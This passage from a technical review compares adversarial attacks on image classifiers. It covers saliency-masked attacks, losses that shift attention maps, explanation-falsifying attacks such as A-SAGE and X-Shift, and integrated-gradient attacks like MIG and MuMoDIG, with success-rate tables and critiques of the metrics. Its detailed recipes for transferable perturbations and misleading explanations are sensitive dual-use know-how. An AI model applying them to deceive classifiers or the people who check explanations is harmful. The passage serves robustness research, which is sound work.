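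Most of Saliency Attack's advantage comes from its search and not from the mask. In a separate test on 1,000 images, Dai and colleagues ran the same search with different masks:

| Search area | Average queries | Success | Success with MAD of 30 or less | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salient region | 1,958 | 93.6% | 86.2% | 3.8% |
| Whole image | 2,563 | 95.5% | 79.6% | 4.2% |
| Outside the salient region | 3,128 | 78.2% | 57.0% | 6.5% |

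Without the mask, the search still changed only about 4% of the pixels. The mask reduced the number of queries by about a quarter and raised the share under the threshold by 6.6 points, but it lowered overall success by 1.9 points. A simpler greedy search in the same salient region succeeded on only 56% of images.

The mask also made attacks harder for a trained detector to catch. The detection rate fell from 89.7% to 67.6% for Parsimonious Attack and from 85.4% to 63.1% for Square Attack. For Saliency Attack it was 50.4%, which Dai and colleagues regard as no better than guessing.

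### How averages flatter masked attacks

Most fidelity metrics average over the whole image, including the part that the attack leaves alone. If a mask covers a share $f$ of the image and the change inside it stays the same, PSNR rises by $10\log_{10}(1/f)$ dB. The next table assumes random changes of plus or minus 16 levels on an image with a standard deviation of 16 in every SSIM window:

| Share of image changed | PSNR, whole image | PSNR, changed region | SSIM, whole image |
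|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 24.05 dB | 24.05 dB | 0.69 |
| 50% | 27.06 dB | 24.05 dB | 0.85 |
| 25% | 30.07 dB | 24.05 dB | 0.92 |
| 10% | 34.05 dB | 24.05 dB | 0.97 |

Confining the change to a quarter of the pixels raises the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) by 6 dB, but the changed patch is no less visible. The gain doesn't come from the explanation, because a randomly placed mask of the same size would produce the same increase.

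The L2 results for Parsimonious Attack show this effect. The attack changes every value by the full budget, so restricting it to 35.5% of the pixels should in itself reduce the norm from 22.17 to about 13.2. The reported norm is almost the same, at 13.47, so the noise on the object was as strong as it was without the mask.

In practice, the change inside the mask often has to grow. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise*, attacked Inception v3 through square masks at the centre of 50 images. They say the masks covered 75%, 50% and 25% of the pixels. But FGSM changes every pixel inside the mask by the same amount, and its average change over the image fell by 43%, 74% and 94%. The percentages therefore probably refer to the side of the square, in which case the smallest mask would have covered only about 6% of the image.

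With that mask, PGD's success fell from 100% to 36%, and it needed more than 20 times as many iterations. The average change over the whole image fell by 70%, which Reddy and Gujral present as better imperceptibility. But if the mask covered 6% of the image, the average change inside it was nearly five times as large as in the unmasked attack. The range of the perturbation's values also almost quadrupled. The Carlini and Wagner attack's success fell less, from 82% to 72%.

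A fair report of a masked attack would give the size of the mask and the PSNR both inside the mask and over the whole image. It would also include results for a random mask of the same size, to separate the effect of using the explanation to choose pixels from the effect of the mask's area.

### Where people look

Classifiers often rely on the same regions that viewers look at, such as the cat's eyes in Sen and colleagues' experiment. Saliency Attack tends to alter such regions, including dogs' ears, eyes and noses. Its MAD scores can't show whether this makes the change easier to notice, because MAD models how visible contrast and patterns are but not where people look.

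Tong, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robustness Against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples*, therefore did the opposite and put the larger change in the background. Their dual-perturbation attack has one budget for the foreground, $\epsilon_F$, and a larger one for the background, $\epsilon_B$:

$$\max_{\delta}\; J(x+\delta, y) + \lambda S(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta_F\|_p \le \epsilon_F, \;\; \|\delta_B\|_p \le \epsilon_B$$

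In the ImageNet images, the foreground is the area where DeepGaze II, an eye-fixation model, predicts people will look most. The term $S$ is the share of predicted fixations that still falls there after the attack, so a larger $\lambda$ discourages noise that draws attention to the background. One version of the attack allows noise of up to 4/255 in the foreground and 20/255 in the background.

With L2 budgets of 2 and 20, the attack reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-34 to below 10% on pictures from ten ImageNet classes. The classifier had trained against a total L2 norm of 2, and the attack allowed ten times as much in the background alone, so this result doesn't show that the background is a good place to attack. When Dai and colleagues searched outside the salient region, their attack needed more pixels and still failed more often, which suggests that background attacks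 are possible but less efficient.

In most of Tong and colleagues' tests, more than 90% of the predicted fixations stayed on the foreground. The tests had no human participants, and DeepGaze II supplied both the score and part of the attack's objective, so the attack may have improved the predicted fixations more than the image itself. They argue that the attack avoids suspicion, and accept that viewers may see the background noise provided it doesn't attract attention or obscure the object.

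Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Perception Improvement for Free*, avoid the conflict by setting each pixel's budget with a model of the just-noticeable difference, which allows larger changes in textured areas and where the surroundings are very dark. They report considerably better visual quality at a comparable success rate. The areas that allow larger changes can be in the foreground or the background. A dog's fur, for example, can hide noise even if people look at the dog. An attacker could combine this criterion with a saliency map by changing only textured parts of the region that the model uses.

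*Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues, 2026) uses an image generator to add a secondary object, the carrier, beside the main subject to absorb the change. The attack then steers the whole image towards a target class without masking the gradient. It scales the gradient to a fixed size at each step, so a strong gradient on the carrier leaves less of the step for the subject. For example, if the gradient has length 3 on the subject and 4 elsewhere, the subject receives 3/5 of the step's length. Adding a carrier with a gradient of length 12 would reduce that to 3/13.

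With strong guidance, all attacks reached the target class on ResNet-50, with or without a carrier. The subject's similarity before and after the attack was 0.79 without a carrier and 0.93 or 0.98 with one, depending on the method, as measured by a separate network's features. People chose the intended subject as the main content in 5,398 of 5,400 images, but this doesn't show whether they noticed anything odd, and the carrier is plainly visible.

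### What masking does to transfer

Ozbulak, Peck and colleagues (2020), in *Regional Image Perturbation Reduces L_p Norms of Adversarial Examples*, directly measured how well masked attacks transfer between AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. For each pair of models, they collected 2,000 adversarial images that transferred, then repeated the attack on the same pictures through masks covering about 17%, 28% or 45% of the pixels. On average, 76% still transferred, compared with 100% without masks, since only images that transferred had been selected. The attack had no limit on the change per pixel, so it could compensate for the smaller area.

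The size of the perturbation depended on where the mask was placed. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and VGG-16 as the target, the perturbations that transferred had an average L2 norm of 3.76 without a mask. With the smallest masks, the average was 2.79 for a central square, 3.81 for random pixels and 4.32 for a frame around the edge. But the central square also tripled the average L-infinity distance from 0.02 to 0.06, or from about 5 to 15 levels on the 0–255 pixel scale. Objects in ImageNet photographs are often near the centre, so the result fits the idea that models share important regions. Ozbulak and colleagues didn't use saliency maps, though, and left the search for more precise regions to future work.

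Tong and colleagues report that their dual-perturbation images transfer up to 40% better than PGD images. But the PGD images had a total L2 budget of 2, while the dual-perturbation images had 2 in the foreground and 20 in the background, and this larger budget could easily explain the difference. The source and target models were also all ResNet-34s, differing only in how they were trained.

Jiang and colleagues also found better transfer, but it depended heavily on the carrier. They counted a transfer as successful if the chosen class appeared among another model's top five labels. Without a carrier, this happened for 2.2% of images on average. Carriers from a different class raised the rate to between 3.0% and 7.2%, while carriers from the target class raised it to between 34% and 55%. Pictures with a target-class carrier do contain an object of that class, so a model that lists that class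 among its top five labels has not necessarily made a mistake.

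## Disrupting the attention map that models share

Masked attacks use an explanation to decide where to change the image. Other attacks try to change the explanation itself. The attacker searches for a perturbation that moves or weakens the surrogate's heat map and expects a wrong label to follow.

These attacks assume the shared-attention hypothesis, which holds that classifiers of different designs rely on similar parts of a picture, such as a cat's face. Shifting the surrogate's attention off the face should therefore also damage evidence that other models use. For this to work, heat maps must be similar across models, and moving the map must help cause the error rather than merely accompany it.

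### Adding the map to the loss

Wu, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Samples via Attention*, introduced the attention-guided transfer attack (ATA) to reduce overfitting to the surrogate. It adds a second term to the usual loss:

$$\max_{x^*}\; J(x^*, y) + \lambda\, D\big(H(x^*), H(x)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x^*-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here $H$ is a Grad-CAM heat map for the correct class, $D$ measures how much the map has changed, and $\lambda$ weights that change. Wu and colleagues describe the second term as a regulariser that steers the search towards features that many architectures probably use. They report that ATA beat the best earlier attacks on ImageNet classifiers in white-box and black-box tests. However, it did poorly in Wang and colleagues' later benchmark.

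The two terms overlap more than they seem to. A ResNet averages its last feature maps over all positions and feeds the averages into one linear layer. Before the ReLU step, the cells of its Grad-CAM map therefore add up to the logit of the class, apart from a constant. Take a hypothetical map with four cells, and let $D$ be the L2 distance:

| Change to the map | Cells | Class logit | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
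| None | 4, 2, 1, 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Halve every cell | 2, 1, 0.5, 0 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Erase the map | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 4.6 |
| Reverse the order | 0, 1, 2, 4 | 7 | 5.8 |

Reversing the order changes the map most but leaves the class score the same. Weakening the map lowers the score, which the classification term already encourages. An attack that only maximised $D$ could therefore move the evidence around without lowering the score.

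### Attack on Attention

*Universal Adversarial Attack on Attention and the Resulting Dataset DAmageNet* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2020) tests losses that use only the heat map $h(x,c)$. The method SGLRP computes this map by passing the score of class $c$ back through the network, layer by layer, until every input value has a share of the score.

They tried four ways to change the map. The "suppress" loss shrinks the total of the correct class's map, $\|h(x^*,y)\|_1$. The "distract" loss divides each map by its highest value, so overall strength drops out, and rewards any change in shape:

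$$L_{\text{distract}} = -\left\|\frac{h(x^*,y)}{\max h(x^*,y)} - \frac{h(x,y)}{\max h(x,y)}\right\|_1$$

The other two compare the correct class with the runner-up $s$, the class with the second-highest probability. One minimises the difference between the two maps' totals, and the other minimises the logarithm of their ratio:

$$L_{\log} = \log\|h(x^*,y)\|_1 - \log\|h(x^*,s)\|_1$$

The final attack, Attack on Attention (AoA), combines the log ratio with ordinary cross-entropy, so it still uses the classification loss it is presented as replacing. Only the four separate losses omit cross-entropy.

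Chen and colleagues stopped every attack once the root mean squared change passed 7 brightness levels, which corresponds to a PSNR of about 31 dB. The losses therefore compete at nearly equal distortion. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, all of them fooled the surrogate on almost every image. Their success rates on other models, in percent, were:

| Loss | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-152 | NASNet-Large | Average of seven models |
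|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (PGD) | 67.8 | 46.8 | 28.4 | 44.1 |
| Logit margin (Carlini and Wagner) | 66.6 | 47.3 | 28.8 | 44.5 |
| Difference of map totals | 50.2 | 44.0 | 21.7 | 37.8 |
| Distract | 67.1 | 55.5 | 31.0 | 48.2 |
| Suppress | 66.8 | 54.8 | 33.0 | 48.3 |
| Log ratio of map totals | 74.9 | 59.2 | 36.3 | 54.1 |
| AoA (log ratio and cross-entropy) | 78.7 | 63.9 | 41.0 | 57.4 |

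The distract loss tests the effect of moving the attention map most directly, and it gained only about 4 points over PGD on average. Its largest gain was on ResNet-152, which is similar to the surrogate. The log ratio gained 10 points, but it sums each map over the whole image and so ignores where the relevance lies. Most of AoA's benefit therefore doesn't come from moving attention elsewhere.

Part of the effect may come from the class scores. SGLRP starts from the gradient of a class's probability, which is proportional to that probability. The ratio of two classes' maps therefore includes the ratio of their probabilities, whose logarithm is the logit margin. The margin can't be the whole explanation, because the Carlini and Wagner loss also targets it and did no better than PGD.

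The choice of surrogate affected transfer more than the choice of loss did. AoA's average gain over PGD ranged from about 8 to 15 percentage points across five surrogates, but plain PGD on VGG-19 fooled the other models 72% of the time, compared with 57% for AoA on ResNet-50. AoA on VGG-19 reached 80%. These attacks ran for only about ten iterations, so Suya and colleagues' warning about unfinished attacks applies here too.

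Chen and colleagues then combined AoA with SI, a method that averages the gradient over darker copies of the image, and used all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set to attack VGG-19. They published the resulting images as a test set called DAmageNet. Thirteen undefended models misclassified more than 85% of the images, and five adversarially trained models misclassified more than 70%. Both figures include images that the models already misclassified before the attack.

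### A-SAGE and vision transformers

In a vision transformer, "attention" also refers to the weights that each layer computes to set how much information each image patch takes from every other patch. Unlike a Grad-CAM map, these weights are part of the computation that produces the label.

Zheng, Li and Liu (2026), in *Manipulating the Mind’s Eye*, attack both the weights and a heat map. Their method, A-SAGE, minimises

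$$L = L_{\text{class}} + 0.4\, L_{\text{attn}} + 0.6\, L_{\text{relevance}}.$$

The attention term is the negative entropy of the attention weights, averaged over all layers, heads (parallel sets of weights within a layer) and patches. Weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 over four patches have an entropy of 0.24 bits, while equal weights of 0.25 have the maximum entropy, 2 bits. Minimising the term therefore spreads attention evenly, so the model no longer concentrates on the informative patches.

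The relevance term uses a heat map $R$ from AttnLRP, a relevance method adapted to transformers. The attacker computes the map of the clean image once and divides the patches into a key set $K$, with the highest scores, and a background set $B$. The loss is the difference between their average scores on the altered image:

$$L_{\text{relevance}} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{i \in K} R_i(x^*) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} R_i(x^*)$$

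Minimising the attention term lowers the relevance of the object and raises that of the background. The classification term lowers the correct class's logit, its probability, and its lead in probability over the most likely other class. The attack takes 12 signed steps within a budget of 16/255.

Zheng and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet pictures that every model had classified correctly, and compared it with several others, including MI-FGSM and FDAP, an earlier attack designed for transformers. Some of the success rates are shown below, in percent. ViT-B, CaiT-S and DeiT-B are transformers, ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, and Mixer-B uses neither convolution nor attention.

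| Surrogate | Target | MI-FGSM | FDAP | A-SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-S | ViT-B | 14.8 | 16.7 | 79.4 |
| CaiT-S | DeiT-B | 48.9 | 54.7 | 91.2 |
| CaiT-S | ResNet-50 | 34.8 | 40.4 | 49.7 |
| CaiT-S | Mixer-B | 28.2 | 56.7 | 57.7 |
| ViT-B | CaiT-S | 37.7 | 55.6 | 42.4 |
| ViT-B | DeiT-B | 48.4 | 56.8 | 46.0 |
| ViT-B | ResNet-50 | 35.0 | 37.1 | 21.6 |
| ViT-B | Mixer-B | 35.1 | 64.9 | 29.4 |

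With CaiT-S as the surrogate, A-SAGE far outperforms the other attacks on other transformers. With ViT-B as the surrogate, it loses to FDAP on all four targets and to MI-FGSM on three. Zheng and colleagues suggest that ViT-B's attention is already diffuse, so the entropy term would have little effect. An attacker using A-SAGE therefore has to choose the surrogate carefully.

An ablation of A-SAGE, with a version of DeiT-B as the surrogate, shows how much each loss term contributes. The classification loss alone averaged 76.0% success on eight transformers, one of which was the surrogate itself. Adding either explanation term raised this to about 80%, and adding both raised it to 83.0%. FDAP averaged 59.5% on the same eight models, so A-SAGE had about 16 points of its 24-point lead without either explanation term. On two convolutional networks, the explanation terms raised A-SAGE's average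 from 30.6% to 39.9%, but FDAP still did slightly better at 42.4%.

The results for the rival attacks also warrant some caution. With the same surrogate, MI-FGSM and a variant with random resizing have identical success rates on all four non-transformer models, which looks like a copying error. The row labelled "ATA" refers to a different method from 2022 with the same abbreviation, not to Wu and colleagues' attack.

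### Causing an error and falsifying an explanation

A-SAGE is also meant to deceive a person who checks the heat map. If the map for a wrong label highlights something plausible, the person may accept the label. In one example, ViT-B labels a picture of an espresso as eggnog, and its heat map moves from the dark coffee to the white froth. On the attacked models, the similarity between the original and altered relevance maps clustered around zero. In the espresso example, the maps of two other transformers move to different places, and each model gives a different wrong label.

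Other attacks pursue only this second aim and try to keep the label correct. In *eXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025), the attacker finds the class that the model ranks second and picks a picture that the model confidently assigns to it. The attacker then blends that picture's most influential pixel values into the original at a weight of 3% to 15%. The attack takes one step and requires only the model's predictions and explanations. On a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, it changed saliency maps, integrated gradients and SHAP scores more than random noise did at the same setting.

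Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, attack CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Their attack, X-Shift, pushes the features of individual patches towards another word while a separate term preserves the overall prediction. For example, it can push patches towards "ground" while the prediction stays "bench". On ImageNet, no class probability changed by more than 0.004. The most relevant patches before and after the attack had an intersection over union of 0.45 to 0.55, which means that 62% to 71% of them stayed the same. On the Flickr30k photographs, 84% to 93% stayed the same, so the attack often shifts the map only partly.

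These attacks threaten people who rely on explanations, such as a doctor checking which part of an X-ray led to a diagnosis. They don't make an attacker more successful at changing the predicted label, because they only succeed if that label stays the same.

### How similar the maps are

The published evidence for shared attention is mostly visual. Chen and colleagues show similar-looking heat maps of three images for VGG-19, Inception v3 and DenseNet-121, but they give no measure of similarity. All three networks learned the same 1,000 classes from the same photographs, which should make their maps more similar than those of unrelated models.

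*Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement between vision-language models by computing the overlap between the 20% of patches ranked highest in each model's map. Two random selections of that size would overlap by about 0.11.

| Pair of maps | Overlap of top 20% | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP and CLIP-L | 0.156 | 0.157 |
| SigLIP and CLIP-B | 0.095 | −0.067 |
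| LLaVA and CLIP-L | 0.112 | 0.032 |
| LLaVA and CLIP-B | 0.109 | 0.024 |
| LLaVA and a text-guided map | 0.223 | 0.325 |

Three of the four pairs of models agree no better than chance. These models differ in training data as well as design, so the result doesn't refute the hypothesis for ImageNet classifiers. But it means an attacker can't assume that a surrogate's map resembles the target's.

The text-guided map in the last row comes from Grad-ECLIP, which marks the regions that best match a written description of the picture. This map agrees with LLaVA somewhat better, and Zhang and colleagues use it to extend the idea to vision-language models. Their attack gives every pixel a small base budget and distributes the rest according to the map. They report consistently better transfer than earlier attacks on the image encoder alone. But the formula fixes only the average budget, so if half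 of it is spread evenly and the other half goes to a fifth of the image, the pixels in that fifth can change by three times the average.

An attack may also transfer without targeting shared attention. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) computes Grad-CAM maps for several surrogates and uses gradients from outside the areas they highlight, where the models differ more. This aims to make the attack less dependent on any one surrogate.

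### Whether moving the map causes the error

Heat maps often move when an attack succeeds. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes an attack that shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness. When it turned a picture of a bike into a "goldfish", "dog" or "cat", the heat map highlighted a different region each time. *Attention, Please! Adversarial Defense via Activation Rectification and Preservation* (2018) reports a correlation between attacks and changes in Grad-CAM maps. These findings can mislead because each heat map is computed for a particular class. If researchers draw the map for the predicted label, it changes with the label even when the features inside the network have barely changed.

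An attack can also cause an error while barely moving the attention map. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) compared Grad-CAM maps before and after several attacks, and the maps stayed very similar under DeepFool, which looks for roughly the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. Perhaps the map moves mainly when an attack continues well past the boundary, as transfer attacks usually do. X-Shift does the opposite, moving the map without changing the label. Babadi and Karimipour also report that ordinary attacks on CLIP's predictions did not shift its heat maps in the same way, even with much larger perturbation budgets.

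The best evidence that attention plays a causal role comes from networks that use it in their computation. The model in *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models* (2019) processes an image in several steps using four attention heads. An attack aimed at the label "bloodhound" altered some branches in the background until they slightly resembled a dog, and some of the heads shifted from the main object to the branches. This shift is a plausible way for the attack to produce the wrong label, though this is a single example. A-SAGE's entropy term also acts on attention weights. On its own, it added about 4 points on transformers and 6 on convolutional networks, which have no such weights.

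For convolutional classifiers, the distract loss is the closest thing to a direct test of whether changing the attention map causes misclassification. It does not optimize for a wrong label, yet it fooled ResNet-50 on nearly every image. Changing the map that much evidently also damages the class score, because both depend on the same internal features. But X-Shift can change the map while keeping the label, by adding a term that protects the label, so damage to those features is the more likely cause of the error and the change in the map is a side effect.

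## Replacing the gradient with integrated gradients

Attention attacks add an explanation to the loss. A simpler approach keeps the ordinary attack loop and replaces the gradient with an explanation. TAIG, MIG and MuMoDIG do this with integrated gradients, which add up the gradients of the model's output along a line from a baseline image to the input image. These attacks can transfer much better than plain-gradient attacks. But the same calculation averages the gradient over darker copies of the image, and this averaging alone may produce most of the improvement.

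### TAIG

Huang and Kong (2022), in *Transferable Adversarial Attack based on Integrated Gradients*, introduced TAIG. It computes integrated gradients for the correct class's logit from a black baseline, then steps against their sign:

$$x^*_{t+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x^*_t - \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\text{IG}(x^*_t))\}$$

The attack darkens pixels that support the correct class and brightens pixels that count against it. Huang and Kong argue that this lowers the class score, alters features that other models probably use too, and smooths the gradient so that the attack overfits less. The changes are loosely linked to the class score. On ResNet-50, the integrated gradients had the same sign as the ordinary gradient for 68% of pixel values, compared with the 50% expected from random signs.

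The straight-line version is called TAIG-S. A second version, TAIG-R, adds random noise no larger than the perturbation budget to points along the line and integrates along the resulting zigzag path. The signs of its integrated gradients match the gradient's for only 58% of values, yet it transfers much better.

Huang and Kong compared both with other attacks on 5,000 ImageNet pictures, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16/255. Each TAIG step takes about 30 gradient calculations, so they gave every attack 3,000 calculations per image. SIM, the scale-invariant method, is called SI in the account of DAmageNet. NI-VT corrects each gradient using random points near the image. The fidelity figures come from a separate set of 1,000 images.

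| Attack | Average success on five other models | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIM | 56.0% | 26.0 dB | 0.78 |
| NI-VT | 58.2% | 27.0 dB | 0.82 |
| TAIG-S | 63.8% | 27.7 dB | 0.85 |
| LinBP | 85.1% | 25.8 dB | 0.77 |
| TAIG-R | 88.2% | 26.2 dB | 0.81 |

TAIG-S beat SIM by about 8 points and stayed closer to the original image. TAIG-S never changes a completely black value, because the score of such a value is zero, but this accounts for only about 0.2 dB of the difference in image fidelity.

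The noise in TAIG-R added another 24 points and lowered image fidelity by 1.5 dB. This gain was much larger than the one from SIM to TAIG-S, and nothing suggests that a noisy path explains the model better than a straight one.

### MIG

Ma, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transferable Adversarial Attack for Both Vision Transformers and Convolutional Networks*, combined integrated gradients with momentum. Their method, MIG, is MI-FGSM with a different quantity in the running sum:

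$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\text{IG}(x^*_t)}{\|\text{IG}(x^*_t)\|_1}, \qquad x^*_{t+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x^*_t - \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(g_{t+1})\}$$

The second formula in the published algorithm has a plus sign. If the integrated gradients come from the correct class's probability, a plus sign would raise that probability, so the experiments presumably computed them from a loss instead or reversed the sign.

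MIG approximates the integral with 20 points and takes 25 steps. These are the average success rates on eight other models, five of them transformers, with a budget of 16/255:

| Surrogate | PGD | MI-FGSM | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 38.1% | 64.5% | 85.0% |
| DeiT-B (transformer) | 40.5% | 61.7% | 86.6% |
| VGG-19 (convolutional) | 14.5% | 32.0% | 63.5% |
| Inception v4 (convolutional) | 16.1% | 35.2% | 72.0% |

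In an ablation with the transformer ViT-L as the target, replacing the gradient with integrated gradients raised success by 14 to 33 points, depending on the surrogate, while momentum and the number of steps stayed the same. In a one-step attack, the same change lowered success, from 40.2% to 19.9% with DeiT-S as the surrogate. Ma and colleagues suggest that integrated gradients reflect only the model's prediction, so a single step along them affects the loss too little.

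MIG uses 20 gradients per step and MI-FGSM uses one, so the comparison favours MIG, but the extra computation probably isn't the main reason for its lead. In *Supplementary Material for Transferable Adversarial Attack*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2023) cut the number of integration points from 20 to 6. This brought the running time close to that of a single gradient, because the points can go through the network together. Average success with DeiT-T as the surrogate fell by only 1.9 percentage points to 75.1%, still ahead of the best rival at 69.6%.

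### MuMoDIG

In *Improving Integrated Gradient-based Transferable Adversarial Examples by Refining the Integration Path*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue that MIG borrows too directly from interpretability research. A single path can cross a region where the output changes sharply, and the gradients there may dominate the sum. They first tried averaging over several paths with arbitrary baselines, such as noisy images, but the attacks succeeded far less often. Their final method, MuMoDIG, adds two corrections.

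The first is to use only monotonic paths, on which no pixel value decreases between the baseline and the image. To build a suitable baseline, the attacker sorts the values in each colour channel, splits the list at a random point, and replaces every value with the lowest in its part. For example, values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, split in the middle, become 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5.

The second correction is to transform the image at random before computing each gradient, either by resizing and padding it or by applying an affine transformation. Ren and colleagues found that gradients at neighbouring points on a straight path are very similar, so adding more points does little to reduce overfitting.

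They tested each stage with ResNet-18 as the surrogate, a budget of 16 brightness levels, and 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The averages cover seven other models and five defences:

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| MIG (one path from black) | 50.8% |
| Six arbitrary baselines | 13.6% |
| One monotonic baseline | 53.0% |
| Six monotonic baselines | 56.4% |
| Random transformations, all paths kept | 61.6% |
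| Random transformations, monotonic paths only (MuMoDIG) | 73.9% |

Better baselines account for less than 6 of the 23 points that MuMoDIG gained over MIG. The rest came after Ren and colleagues added the transformations, although the transformations helped far more once the team discarded the non-monotonic paths.

MuMoDIG's lead over MIG was largest with Swin-T as the surrogate, at 37.3 points. MuMoDIG had the highest average of the five attacks for five of the six surrogates, and MIG had the lowest for all six. Ren and colleagues allowed every attack six extra inputs per step, and running times were similar, at 0.19 to 0.28 seconds per image. MuMoDIG fooled the Baidu Cloud image recognition service on 91 of 100 images, compared with 87 for SIA, the best of the other attacks in that test.

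### Attribution or averaging?

Ma and colleagues attribute MIG's transfer to implementation invariance: if two networks give the same output for every input, their integrated gradients are also the same, however the networks work internally. This can't explain why integrated gradients do better than ordinary gradients, which share the property because identical functions have identical slopes. Any adversarial image would also transfer between two networks with identical outputs, whichever method produced it.

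Both Ma and colleagues and Huang and Kong also show that integrated gradients look similar across models. Part of this similarity is built into the formula. With a black baseline, $x'_i = 0$, and the score of a pixel value is

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(ax)}{\partial x_i}\, da.$$

The factor $x_i$ is the brightness of the value, which is the same for every model. It makes each map resemble the photograph, and so the maps resemble one another. Brightness is never negative, so it doesn't affect the sign of the score, except that a black value scores zero. The sign otherwise depends only on the average gradient over copies of the image at brightness levels from 0 to 100%. Huang and Kong make the same point, describing TAIG-S as adding up gradients from images of varying intensity.

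SIM does nearly the same thing without drawing on explanation methods. It averages the gradient of the loss over five copies of the image, at full, half, quarter, eighth and sixteenth brightness. MIG's momentum complicates the comparison slightly, because it adds up several steps before taking the sign. But the perturbation budget keeps each pixel value within 16 levels of the original, so the brightness factor stays nearly constant from step to step for all but dark pixels.

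The February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues tested both attacks with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, a budget of 16/255 and ten steps. DIM, which randomly resizes and pads the image, is a useful comparison. HGD is a defence designed to remove the perturbation before classification.

| Target | MI-FGSM | MIG | SIM | DIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 57.9% | 69.0% | 70.2% | 71.0% |
| Inception v3 | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.1% | 57.1% |
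| ViT | 14.5% | 24.8% | 24.5% | 27.5% |
| Swin | 28.1% | 44.3% | 43.5% | 45.3% |
| HGD | 17.9% | 35.5% | 35.6% | 42.0% |
| Average of all 13 models and defences | 38.3% | 47.9% | 47.9% | 49.6% |

MIG and SIM have the same average and differ by at most 1.2 points on each of the 13 models. Attacks with similar averages don't always match this closely. DIM averages only 1.7 points higher, but differs from MIG by 5 points on Inception v3 and 6.5 on HGD.

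MIG and SIM are probably almost the same attack, and MIG's gain over MI-FGSM probably comes from averaging over darker copies. This is an inference from the formula and the scores, since Wang and colleagues don't compare the two attacks in this way. It also assumes a black baseline, which Huang and Kong used. Ren and colleagues also describe MIG as using a black baseline, while Ma and colleagues say only that the baseline is usually black. Wang and colleagues don't name a baseline in their summary of MIG, but a black one should produce results this close to SIM's.

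Some results suggest that integrated gradients and SIM aren't fully interchangeable. TAIG-S beat SIM by 8 points in Huang and Kong's comparison. That could be because TAIG-S averages over 30 evenly spaced brightness levels, while three of SIM's five copies are at a quarter brightness or less. TAIG-S also uses the logit instead of the loss. Ma and colleagues found that adding MIG to SIM, DIM or a similar method called TIM raised success by about 5 to 23 points, so MIG's finer average may help even when SIM is already in use.

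Baselines other than black provide a better test, because they can give the attribution and the average gradient opposite signs. Suppose a pixel's value is 0.4 and its average gradient for the correct class is 2. With a black baseline, its attribution is 0.8, and the attack correctly darkens it. With a baseline of 0.7, its attribution is (0.4 − 0.7) × 2, or −0.6, and the attack brightens it, which helps the correct class. The negative attribution is the wrong direction for an attack, even though it is a valid explanation, since being darker than the baseline did lower the class score.

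This is why arbitrary baselines did so badly in Ren and colleagues' experiment. Success fell to 18.6% even on the surrogate, where MIG reached 100%. They conclude that an attack needs each score to have the right sign, while an explanation depends more on the score's size. For the same reason, they argue against using BlurIG, GIG and IDGI in attacks. These refinements of integrated gradients were designed to give better explanations, but their paths aren't guaranteed to be monotonic.

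TAIG-R's zigzag path isn't monotonic either, and its attacks transferred very well. The path still runs from a black image to the input image overall, so its reversals may largely cancel out.

An attack can also average gradients along a path without computing an attribution. The path-augmented method (PAM) blends the image with several base images and accumulates the gradients, but it doesn't multiply them by the distance from the base image. It averaged 55.8% in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, 8 percentage points more than MIG.

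The accuracy of the integral seems to matter little as well. With a budget of 8/255, TAIG-S stayed at about 33% success when the number of points rose from 20 to 70. By default, MuMoDIG uses one point on each path, 65% of the way from the baseline to the image, so it does not really compute an integral. Ren and colleagues increased one setting at a time from 1 to 50. Average success rose from 59.2% to 67.9% with more points on the path, and to 82.8% with more transformations.

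MuMoDIG also did well in the benchmark, with an average of 65.2%. TAIG's success rate stayed below 50% on every model except the surrogate, and it did worse than MI-FGSM on VGG-16. TAIG may not have finished, because the benchmark allowed only ten steps and Huang and Kong had used 100 at this budget.

### Better saliency maps and transfer

If the explanation contributes something beyond averaging, better explanations should produce better attacks. *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) puts five kinds of saliency map into the MIG procedure, with a budget of 10/255 and ten steps, and also scores the maps by deletion and insertion. Both metrics track the probability of the class as pixels change, starting with the highest-ranked. A good map gives a low score when those pixels are deleted from the image and a high score when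 they are added to a blank one.

The next table averages their results over four models for map quality and six for attack success:

| Saliency map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 16.4 | 61.6 | 59.1% |
| SmoothGrad | 15.3 | 64.0 | 60.2% |
| Variance gradient | 14.5 | 64.3 | 61.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 13.4 | 66.5 | 67.4% |
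| RISE | 15.3 | 63.4 | 24.6% |

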